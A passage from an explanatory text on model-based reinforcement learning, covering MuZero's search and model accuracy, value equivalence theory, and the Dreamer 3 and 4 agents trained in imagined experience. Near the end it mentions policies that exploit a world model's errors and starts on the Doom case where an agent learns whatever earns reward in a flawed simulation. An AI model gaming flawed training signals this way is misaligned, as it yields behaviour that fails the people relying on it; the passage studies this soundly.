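Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. Without being given the rules, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human testers' level, against 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753 points.

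A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, reran the search on old experience with the latest network, which produced fresh policy targets without new play. Trained on only 200 million frames per game, it reached a median score of 731 per cent, compared with 431 per cent for the best model-free agent trained on the same number of frames.

Search already seemed to matter more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program played well even when it followed its policy network alone.

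### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to set policy targets, choose moves during training, and choose moves after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by training versions of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a toy version of Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full MuZero got 100.

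| Search sets the policy targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| One step ahead only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the gain came from using search during training. Search gave the network better targets and better experience to learn from, because an agent that plays well reaches situations that a weak player never sees. With both, the policy network alone reached about 90 per cent of full strength.

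Two tasks were large exceptions to the median. Without search in the test, the score fell to 55.5 in Go and 32.6 in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a double pendulum and balance it. The Go agent won 40 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, compared with 72 per cent when it could search. Some tasks also needed one particular use of search in training. Sokoban agents that used search only to choose moves learned nothing, and neither did Acrobot agents that used it only to set targets.

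The search often didn't have to go deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, agents still learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in those two tasks but reduced it in Minipacman.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether looking ahead at the moment of choice helps in unfamiliar situations, like the ledge with a mattress below it, where it should help most. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then gave them new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores only very slightly, and beyond 125 simulations it made them sharply worse. Even with a perfect simulator, the agents scored well below what they could have reached by training on the new mazes.

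In another experiment, they replaced the tree search with one that tried every action in turn and ignored the policy prior. Performance collapsed, again even with a perfect simulator. The simulator correctly predicted the result of each action, but the agent's value estimates were apparently poor for actions it rarely took, so the search favored bad moves whose value it overestimated.

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) took the argument further with an agent that learned a model as a training aid, acted directly from its policy network without deep search, and matched MuZero on Atari. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that search did much better than the policy network alone throughout training on Breakout and two simple control tasks, even though the model's evaluations of unfamiliar courses of action were poor. So search at the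 moment of choice can help a lot, depending on the task and on how much the policy network still has to learn.

### Learning from two simulations

MuZero's original search needs a fair number of simulations before the network can learn anything from it. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) illustrated the difficulty with three actions whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third action has a value of 1, and the other two have a value of 0. An agent that samples actions from the prior without searching earns 0.2 on average. If it instead searches only the two most probable actions and takes the better one, it never considers the third and earns nothing.

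Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, adds random noise to the logarithm of each action's prior probability and examines the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing actions at random without repeats, favouring the more probable ones. In the example, two draws include the third action 49 per cent of the time. The program then chooses an action by combining the same noise and prior with the values it has found. Danihelka and colleagues proved that, if those values are correct, the choice is on average at least as good as the policy network's own.

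In 9×9 Go, the original MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Training with four simulations was also about 24 times faster per step than training with 200. In the main test, however, every agent had 800 simulations per move, and playing strength still depended on the number of simulations. The experiment shows that a very small search can be enough to improve a policy during training, but not that two simulations are enough to play Go well.

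### Recent results with robots and simulated bodies

Work from 2026 makes search look more useful for controlling bodies than it did in 2020. A robot arm can move by any amount, so the program has to search over a sample of possible movements. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) divides the range of each movement into steps and runs several rounds of search at each time step, keeping the best candidate from each round. It achieved the best overall results on two standard collections of control tasks, one built around humanoid robots.

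Searching before each action also now takes less computation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to improve its own plans. The network matched or beat the strongest existing planners with 9 rollouts per decision, while the strongest of those planners used 9,000. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), comparing only four candidate action sequences raised a robot's success rate by about 15 per cent. The gain was larger when the original policy was weaker, but training the policy further helped more than search did.

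Judging the candidates is still a weak point. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a system produced 16 candidate plans at each of 64 decision points. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time and choosing by a learned value 51.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Always choosing the best candidate would have succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time.

### With search on and with search off

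When MuZero uses search, it meets all four conditions for an internal trial. It generates candidate actions without performing them, although the prior may leave some out. The dynamics function predicts what follows from each. This counts as predicting consequences even though the hidden state need not describe the world, because it yields a definite forecast of rewards that experience can prove wrong. MuZero evaluates the candidates using its value estimates.

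It is hard to establish in rats that a choice depends on a prediction, but it is easy to check here because an experimenter can change a predicted value and run the search again. Suppose every simulation of driving off had returned 0.6, with everything else in the example unchanged. Driving off would have received four of the six visits and the ramp two, so the robot would have driven off the edge.

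With search off, MuZero runs the representation and prediction functions once each and follows the policy. It never calls the dynamics function, so it makes no explicit prediction about any candidate action. Its move is therefore a reflex, even though thousands of internal trials shaped the policy. The policy network might still carry out something like a trial within its layers, but showing that would take evidence from inside the network. Scores alone can't show it, even when they are nearly equal, as in the Atari game Hero, where MuZero's median was 29,917 with search and 29,970 without.

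## Models that predict only rewards and values

MuZero is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the predicted hidden state has no target of its own. MuZero's model can therefore omit or distort anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies.

A model that predicts only rewards and values can ignore details that don't matter for planning. The camera on the robot at the ledge delivers hundreds of thousands of numbers per picture, and most of them describe walls, shadows and people walking past. A network trained to predict the next picture may use up its capacity on these and have too little left for the ledge. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what matters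 to planning. They proved that the usual method, which picks the model that makes the observed events most probable, can miss a model that would be perfect for planning, even when the network can represent it. In their experiments, models trained for planning led to better policies than models trained in the usual way, especially when the networks were small.

Some details affect reward too little to be worth learning. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) considers an agent that acts in many worlds at once, where the *n*th world gives a reward of at most 1/*n* per step, so the first can give up to 1 and the hundredth only 0.01. An agent that tries to learn all of them will eventually collect the most reward, but it will take far longer to perform well. The paper's algorithm instead looks for the simplest model that keeps the loss of reward within a chosen limit.

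### The Bellman update

Grimm and colleagues made precise what a model can leave out by using the *Bellman update*, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning. It takes a policy *π* and a function *v*, which assigns a number to every situation, and replaces the number for situation *s* with

(*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*)(*s*) = the expected value of [*r* + *γ* × *v*(*s*′)].

Here *r* is the reward for the next step and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the policy's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. Repeating the update brings the numbers closer and closer to the true value of following *π*, wherever they start.

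Suppose a corridor has two squares, west and east, with a wall at each end. A robot can go left or right, and stays where it is if it bumps into a wall. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the east square, which has a charger, and 0 for each step it begins on the west square. A coloured lamp on the ceiling switches between red and green whenever the robot bumps into a wall, but has no effect on the reward. There are four possible situations, one for each combination of square and colour.

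Suppose *γ* is 0.5, the policy is "always go right", and all values start at zero. The first update gives 0 for the west square and 1 for the east. The second gives 0.5 and 1.5, the third gives 0.75 and 1.75, and the values approach 1 and 2. The calculation doesn't use the lamp's colour, so a model with only two states, west and east, produces the same results.

### Value equivalence

Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if the Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. The two-state model is value-equivalent to the corridor for all policies and functions that don't depend on the lamp.

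Enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions rules out models. For example, one function might give 1 to red situations and 0 to green ones. Its update depends on whether the lamp will be red after the next step, so a model can get it right only by predicting the lamp's color. Grimm and colleagues proved that only a perfect model is left when the sets include all policies and all functions. This defeats the purpose of predicting only rewards and values, which is to let the model leave out other details.

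A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if, from every situation, each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. The model and the environment can differ on single steps as long as the totals agree.

They also proved that this is enough for planning if the set contains every *deterministic* policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. The proof uses the fact that, in problems of this kind, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value also ranks them correctly, so the best one in the model is also optimal in the real environment.

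The two-state model does not meet this condition, because it cannot evaluate a policy such as "go right only when the lamp is green". It still leads to the best plan, since no policy that depends on the lamp gets more reward than always going right.

### A new policy and a changed reward

The guarantee fails if the model has been fitted to too few policies. Suppose the robot has only ever gone left, and its model is properly value-equivalent for that policy alone. A two-state model in which going right does nothing at all would meet this standard:

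| Policy | Real value, west | Real value, east | Model's value, west | Model's value, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A planner using this model on the west square would assign zero value to both left and right, so it would have no reason to try the direction that leads to the charger. The model is wrong about that move even though its predictions are correct for everything the robot has done.

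Training cannot cover every policy because there are too many. The corridor has 16 deterministic policies, and a world with 20 situations and 5 actions has about 95 trillion. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a modest assumption about MuZero's value errors, its training pushes its model towards proper value equivalence for only the policy it is currently following. When they also trained the model to predict the values of stored past policies, the median score on 57 Atari games rose slightly but significantly.

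Changing the reward causes a different failure. Suppose the robot now gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins under a red light, and the planner uses the better two-state model, which correctly predicts that going right leads east. If the lamp is green, the robot should bump into a wall once. After that it should walk back and forth without touching a wall, which keeps the lamp red and has a value of 2. But the two-state model cannot represent the lamp's colour. With its old reward predictions, the planner sends the robot to the east wall, where it bumps at every step and the lamp keeps switching. This has a value of only about 1.33, even if the lamp starts red. Retraining only the reward predictions would not help, because the model would still have to predict the same reward for the east square under both colours.

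Rats face a similar situation in the devaluation test, because a rat that had stored only how good each lever was would have to relearn those values.

### How accurate MuZero's model is

He and colleagues measured how closely trained MuZero models match the theory. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, all in versions without chance events. They then ran the learned models forward from situations the agents had reached in their own play and compared the predicted reward with the reward the same actions earned in the actual task.

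The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). In each game, training had run the model forward for that same number of steps. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected its training data.

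He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because a trained agent varies its actions less and so gathers less evidence about the alternatives.

Models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agent followed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because if the model undervalues a better policy, deeper search will not find it.

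To see what the errors did to planning, He and colleagues took away the value network, which can make up for a poor model, and scored each new node by playing on at random inside the model. They then ran the search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike:

| Task | Learned model with a uniform prior | Learned model with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | Beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
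| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy network |

Even with the policy prior, the gains in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were small compared with those from the same search with the true model. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar collapse, apparently caused by bad value estimates. Here the value network had been removed, which suggests that the gap was due to errors in the learned model itself.

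Besides saving time, the policy prior keeps the search on actions that the agent often takes, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, early in training, the sequences explored under the policy prior had smaller prediction errors than those explored under the uniform prior.

This limits how far internal trials can replace dangerous real ones. Internal trials are most useful for actions the agent has never taken, but a model like MuZero's is least reliable for those actions. The prior protects the search from the model's errors by steering it away from such actions. A robot that has always taken the ramp has little evidence about driving off the ledge. Its model could put the risk of a cracked axle at one in a hundred or one in two, and its training would not have corrected either estimate.

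The finding comes from three fairly simple tasks and the original form of MuZero. Many later systems add other training signals, and He and colleagues suspect that models trained to reconstruct observations, as Dreamer's is, may handle unfamiliar situations better when data are scarce. Some evidence from inside MuZero fits this finding. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a decoder network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. The decoder placed the stones accurately for board positions from the end of training but did worse on positions from the beginning, which the finished agent no longer met in play. In Breakout, the ball was sometimes missing from the picture. MuZero could hardly play Breakout well without tracking the ball, so some of the error probably comes from the decoder.

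### A bias against uncertain outcomes

MuZero's dynamics function always gives the same output for the same input. Designers may prefer a *stochastic* model, which draws its prediction at random and so can represent an action that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's type of *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is *uncalibrated* for such models. This means that the model with the lowest loss may be wrong, even when the data are plentiful and the network could represent the right one.

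Suppose, for example, that driving off the ledge actually cracks the robot's axle three times in ten, and that an intact robot is worth 10 and a broken one 0. The model samples one of these two outcomes, and the training loss is the squared difference between the value of the sampled outcome and the value of the actual one.

- An accurate model predicts a crack 30 per cent of the time. Its draw disagrees with the real outcome in 42 per cent of cases, and each disagreement costs 100, so its average loss is 42.
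- A model that never predicts a crack disagrees with reality in only 30 per cent of cases, so its average loss is 30.

Training would therefore favour the model in which the axle never cracks. That model assigns driving off a value of 10, when the true average is 7. The accurate model scores worse because the formula penalises variation in its predictions, even though the real outcomes vary just as much.

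Voelcker and colleagues proposed estimating the variance of the model's predictions and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the variance is 21 for the accurate model and zero for the other. The corrected losses are therefore 21 and 30, so the accurate model has the lower loss. Estimating the variance requires at least two draws from the same starting point, which is easy with a model but would be impossible with a real robot at a real ledge.

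The correction fixes only the average. MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and it can pull the value of an intact robot towards that of a broken one just because the model predicted an intact robot when the real one was broken. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately. The usual method does this by comparing the value of a real situation with the reward and the value of the real situation that followed.

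The corrected loss gave the most accurate values on small artificial problems, except those with almost no randomness. It also clearly improved control of a simulated humanoid when it trained both the model and the values, though it made less difference for a simulated dog.

The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct average value one step ahead even when the world is random. For the ledge, it would predict a single hidden state worth 7, which corresponds to neither an intact robot nor a broken one. This is enough to choose the action with the best average, but a designer could not tell from that value how often the robot breaks.

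### Whether a model must resemble the world

Grimm and colleagues found a stranger case in a grid of four rooms, where an agent can only move up, down, left or right. They picked a random model that was properly value-equivalent for all policies and ran the policy that works best in the real grid inside it. In the model, the agent repeatedly moved diagonally, but the errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value.

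Craik required a model to share its target's structure only in the aspects under consideration. The grid model meets this requirement if value is the only such aspect, but not if someone wants to know which square the agent will reach next.

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that a representation need not resemble what it represents. On this view, almost anything can represent anything else, as long as it is adequate for its user's purpose. For example, someone can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table to show where three Lithuanian cities lie, even though the pepper mill is nothing like Kaunas. Scientists likewise learn a great deal from models that are literally false.

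The two views are closer than they look, because Pesonen concedes that, in practice, a model could hardly support correct and interesting inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure. The saltshaker works because its position relative to the other objects matches the map. The remaining dispute is over whether a model must resemble its target to count as a model, or whether resemblance is just what usually makes a model useful.

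For internal trials, likeness matters most when the purpose changes. Pesonen gives the example of an employee who receives a new task in the same office. The old habits no longer fit, and the employee needs to know what leads to what. A model that is adequate only for the old task may be useless here, as the two-state model was once the reward depended on the lamp. Nobody can easily check whether a model is adequate for a purpose that has not yet come up.

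Training an agent for many goals may solve much of this problem. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn the value of each action without building an explicit world model, and asked when those values determine how the environment works. A single reward may not be enough. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the values show how far from the exit each move leaves the agent, but not which of several equally distant squares it has reached. If the environment is deterministic, almost any reward that varies more between states would be enough to determine the dynamics. In some environments with randomness, no single reward is enough, even given the values of every policy at every discount factor. If there are at least as many rewards as states, and the rewards are varied enough, then in general only the true dynamics fit the values.

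In practice, Letcher and colleagues needed far fewer. They trained agents to move the tip of a jointed arm to four positions, and worked out what model of the arm would make each agent's values consistent. The values were only roughly right, but the extracted model was highly accurate. Policies trained entirely inside this model did almost as well as possible on goals the agents had never pursued, including turning the joints at a set speed, although the original training had rewarded only position. In another task, driving a car up a hill, agents trained on positions and agents trained on speeds had almost identical models.

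These agents had simple, predictable environments, and the experimenters had to extract the models before any planner could use them. Still, the results suggest why a model built for one purpose can differ so much from the world, and why one that serves many purposes has much less freedom to do so. The corridor robot could ignore the lamp because only the charger mattered. If its designers had sometimes rewarded it for red light and sometimes for green, it would have had to learn how the lamp works.

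## How Dreamer learns from imagined experience

Dreamer, a family of agents developed largely at Google DeepMind, differs from MuZero in two ways. Its world model learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, so it has to represent something like the corridor's lamp even when the lamp has no effect on reward. Dreamer also uses its model to practise in advance, whereas MuZero uses its own to search before each move. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had already built practice in a learned model into a program called Dyna in the early 1990s.

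### Dyna's real and imagined steps

Dyna repeatedly takes a situation, uses its policy to choose an action, obtains the reward and the next situation, and then adjusts its values and policy. Sometimes it takes the action in the real environment and also uses the result to update its world model. At other times, it uses the model to predict the result. Dyna applies the same learning rule in both cases, so an imagined dead end changes the policy just as a real one does.

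In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a grid of 54 squares, with a reward only at the goal. One version learned from real steps alone, and others added 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one. The version with 100 generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it already had directions for much of the maze, because imagined steps had carried the goal's value back from square to square, while the version without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

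Sutton then blocked the maze's short path and opened a longer one, and two of three versions found the new route after about 800 steps. Opening a shortcut was a harder test, because the old path still worked and following it gave no sign that the model was out of date. Only one version found the shortcut. It had a bonus for trying actions it had not taken in the actual maze for a long time, though the bonus slightly reduced the reward it earned while the maze stayed the same. Imagined practice could not replace trying those actions in the actual maze, because the model had no record of the shortcut.

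Dreamer does no planning between perceiving and acting. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes Dyna's behaviour as "fully reactive" for the same reason.

### From pictures to a policy

Dyna could store its maze in a table, but no table could list every picture a camera might take. Dreamer therefore compresses what it sees and does its imagining in the compressed form. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced the third version, Dreamer 3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and published the final account in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). It works as follows:

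1. Encode: a network turns each observation into a compact code.
2. Learn the dynamics: a second network, which carries a memory from step to step, uses the codes and actions so far to predict the next code before the next observation arrives. Further networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the observation from the code and the memory. Recorded experience provides the right answers.
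3. Imagine: starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, and the policy chooses again, for 15 steps.
4. Score: a value network called the *critic* estimates the reward still to come, and the program combines its estimates with the predicted rewards.
5. Update the policy: actions that turned out better than the critic expected become more probable, and actions that turned out worse become less so. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy exploring.

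The agent goes on acting in the real environment throughout, and all the networks keep learning from the growing record.

The model predicts probabilities for the next code and samples a code from them, so two rollouts with the same actions can end differently. This can't happen with MuZero's deterministic model. In an accurate model of Dreamer's type, the axle would crack in about three of every ten imagined drops.

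### The lambda-return

A 15-step rollout stops long before most tasks are finished, so Dreamer has to decide how far to trust the rewards predicted along the way and how far to trust the critic. It uses a weighted mixture called the *lambda-return*. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a factor *c* added for the end of an episode, the return from step *t* is

*R*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *γ* × *c*<sub>t</sub> × [(1 − *λ*) × *v*<sub>t+1</sub> + *λ* × *R*<sub>t+1</sub>].

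Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted reward for the step, and *v*<sub>t+1</sub> is the critic's value for the situation it leads to. The factor *c*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the end of the rollout there is no later return, so the critic's value takes its place. Dreamer 3 sets *λ* to 0.95 and the discount factor *γ* to 0.997.

Suppose the robot at the ledge imagines the first three of the six steps down the ramp, each with a reward of −1. The true values of the situations it reaches are 5, 6 and 7. The critic is still learning and puts them at 2, 3 and 7, so it is right only about the one nearest the workbench. With *γ* rounded to 1, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

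| Step | Critic's value for the situation reached | Lambda-return from this step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.85 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4.85 ≈ 3.71 |

The true value of taking the ramp is 4, so 3.71 is a good estimate. With *λ* at 0, the robot would have relied on the critic after one step and estimated −1 + 2 = 1. With *λ* at 1, it would have got 4, but only because the critic valued the last situation correctly. Any error in that value would have changed the estimate by the same amount.

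If the critic had valued the ledge at 1, the imagined trip went better than expected, and training makes the ramp more probable. Driving off gives a return of 9 if the robot survives and delivers the parcel in one step, and −101 if the axle cracks and the episode ends. With a crack in three of ten rollouts, the average is −24, as in the earlier explicit calculation, and the policy gradually stops choosing the drop. The policy doesn't need the risk as an input, because the risk affects how often the imagined drops end badly.

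Dreamer 3 trained on about 480 imagined steps for every real step in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. It made one training update for every 32 real steps, and each update started imagined rollouts from 1,024 recorded situations.

### Dreamer 3

Reinforcement-learning programs usually need careful adjustment for each new task. Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer 3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. They used the same *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training, for every task, except that the amount of training per real step varied with the benchmark. Dreamer 3 matched or beat specialised programs in most domains, and it outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free method, in all eight.

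Much of the effort went into making one configuration work with rewards of very different sizes. For example, the program compresses large numbers by replacing *x* with the natural logarithm of |*x*| + 1 and keeping the original sign. A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a penalty of −100 becomes −4.6, so a single large penalty does not dominate the network's training.

Dreamer 3 did better than MuZero overall on Atari with a fraction of the computation, though not on every game. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 3 scored 384 on Breakout, while MuZero scored 799. On Montezuma's Revenge, Dreamer 3 scored 1,852 and MuZero scored zero, but PPO scored 2,368 without a world model.

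Dreamer's best-known result is from Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player in a randomly generated world must first obtain a chain of other items, from logs to an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 3 received one point for each of 12 milestones and had no human examples to copy. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play, and none of the comparison programs found any. By the end of training, the agents still obtained a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

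Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier by shortening the time needed to break a block, which normally means holding down a button for hundreds of steps. They calculated that an untrained policy with 25 actions would otherwise have a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>560</sup> of breaking a wooden block. Imagination would have been little help, because the model learns from the agent's own experience, and an agent that has never broken a block gives it no examples of one breaking.

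To find out what the model's training contributed, Hafner and colleagues removed one part of it at a time on 14 tasks, a method called *ablation*. In one version, they stopped reward and value predictions from shaping the codes. In another, they stopped the reconstruction of observations from doing so. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, an *unsupervised* objective, which needs no rewards or labels.

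The ablation result is compatible with the argument for predicting only rewards and values, because that argument concerned what a finished model needs to contain, and the ablation tested what a model can learn from. A Minecraft episode of up to 36,000 steps offers at most 12 milestone rewards, but every step supplies a new 64-by-64-pixel image. Like Tolman's unrewarded rats, Dreamer can therefore learn a good deal about its surroundings before it has any reason to use the knowledge.

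### Dreamer 4

Learning by real play would be unsafe for many robots. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 without any. They used recordings of paid players, 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with the matching mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent first touched the game when they tested it. Training had three phases:

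1. World-model pretraining: one network learns to compress the video, and a much larger one learns to predict what comes next, given the player's actions.
2. Agent finetuning: the larger network receives a task, such as "mine iron ore", and learns to predict which actions the players took and when they earned a reward. Learning a policy by copying people in this way is called *behavioural cloning*.
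3. Imagination training: the policy practises inside the world model, starting from recorded moments. The program scores its rollouts with lambda-returns and updates only the policy and the value estimates.

The dynamics network stays frozen in the third phase, so practising cannot change the model's predictions. The parts of the network that predict the video do not receive the current task as input, so an instruction to mine a diamond cannot by itself make the model predict one. Hafner and colleagues also trained these parts on an ordinary sample of the recordings, because a sample chosen for its successes would have made the model predict success too often.

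A penalty discourages the policy from straying from the *behavioural prior*, a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players. The penalty is 0.3 times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With only two actions, raising the probability of one to 90 per cent brings a penalty of 0.11 if it was 50 per cent under the prior, but 1.15, about ten times as much, if it was 1 per cent. The penalty probably also limits model exploitation, in which a policy exploits the model's errors, because it discourages rare actions, of which the recordings contain few examples. MuZero's policy prior protects its search in much the same way.

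Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table shows how often four of the agents obtained each item, as a percentage of episodes. The second agent started from Gemma 3, a general model already trained on images and text.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
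| Dreamer 4 before imagination training | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Learning to predict video helped the agent even before imagination training. After learning this, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of episodes through imitation alone. Imagination training raised this to 29 per cent and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to about 13. It made almost no difference to the stone pickaxe, which the agent could already make reliably by copying people.

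The diamonds came from only seven episodes. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks, from mining logs to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out the order itself. The 0.7 per cent can't be compared directly with Dreamer 3's 0.4 per cent, because Dreamer 3 had simpler controls, faster block-breaking and shorter episodes, and had practised in the real game.

A person also attempted 16 tasks inside the world model, which generated the game in real time in response to mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14, including building a wall and riding a boat. In the best earlier model, the large version of Oasis, the player completed five, partly because Oasis filled in whole structures after a few blocks. This is a useful check on Dreamer's world model because the player could choose actions that Dreamer's policy would not have taken. But the model can draw on only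 the last 9.6 seconds, so it can support practice at mining a block much better than practice at finding the way back to a cave. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed without cause.

### Acting without imagining

When Dreamer 3 acts in the real environment, it encodes the new observation, updates its memory and samples an action from its policy's probabilities. Hafner and colleagues describe this as sampling "without lookahead". The trained agent's actions are reflexes by the definition used here, because deleting the networks that predict the next code, the reward and the value would not change its behavior.

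Dreamer did all its generation, prediction and evaluation during training, like the robot that practised overnight. In Popper's terms, the bad hypotheses died before the agent reached the ledge. Dreamer's world model might predict a soft landing on a new mattress, but the robot would still take the ramp until further training changed its policy.

Dreamer saves time when acting because a single pass through its policy replaces a search. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same line of research, instead used its model to plan when choosing an action. PlaNet drew many random action sequences, predicted their results in compressed form, and drew new sequences resembling the best ones.

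### Successors that imagine while acting

Several projects from 2026 return to using imagination while the agent is acting. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) let Dreamer-type agents keep training during the test. Their main test was Memory Maze, in which an agent has to keep finding coloured objects in a maze it has never seen. After each step, the agent updates its world model on both old recordings and what it has just seen, and trains its policy on new imagined rollouts.

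In the largest mazes, this raised the best agent's average score from 42.0 to 54.1, compared with 67.7 for a human player. The benefit grew as the agent saw more of the maze. To check whether extra computation explained the gain, Burchi and colleagues used a simplified two-dimensional version of the mazes and gave the agents the same amount of additional training on old recordings alone. The best agent's score rose only from 171.6 to 171.7, while training that included the new maze raised it to 244.3.

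Such an agent could learn about the mattress during the episode and change its policy accordingly. Each action is still a reflex, but the agent may have acquired it seconds earlier. Learning during the episode makes the agent slower to run, and an episode in the largest mazes took about 39 minutes.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) again has the agent test actions in its world model when choosing what to do. Its policy proposes several sequences of actions, and the world model predicts where each would lead. The program then calculates how small changes to the actions would alter the predicted result, and adjusts the actions to improve it. It also penalizes plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. The method outperformed the strongest existing methods it was compared with, as well as a version of itself that searched by random sampling.

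*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes another system, which adjusts the policy itself while the agent is in use. The paper argues that the move from Dreamer to TD-MPC, a family of agents that plan before each action, is evidence that using a model while the agent is acting can beat using it only in training. But the evidence is more mixed. In tests by Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 3 matched TD-MPC2 on simulated robots when both received direct measurements of the robot's body, and beat it when both worked from images.

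## Training in generated worlds and the errors agents exploit

An agent that practises inside a world model learns whatever earns reward there, even if it would fail in the real environment. In the classic case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to avoid. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The agent practised only in a learned copy of the level.

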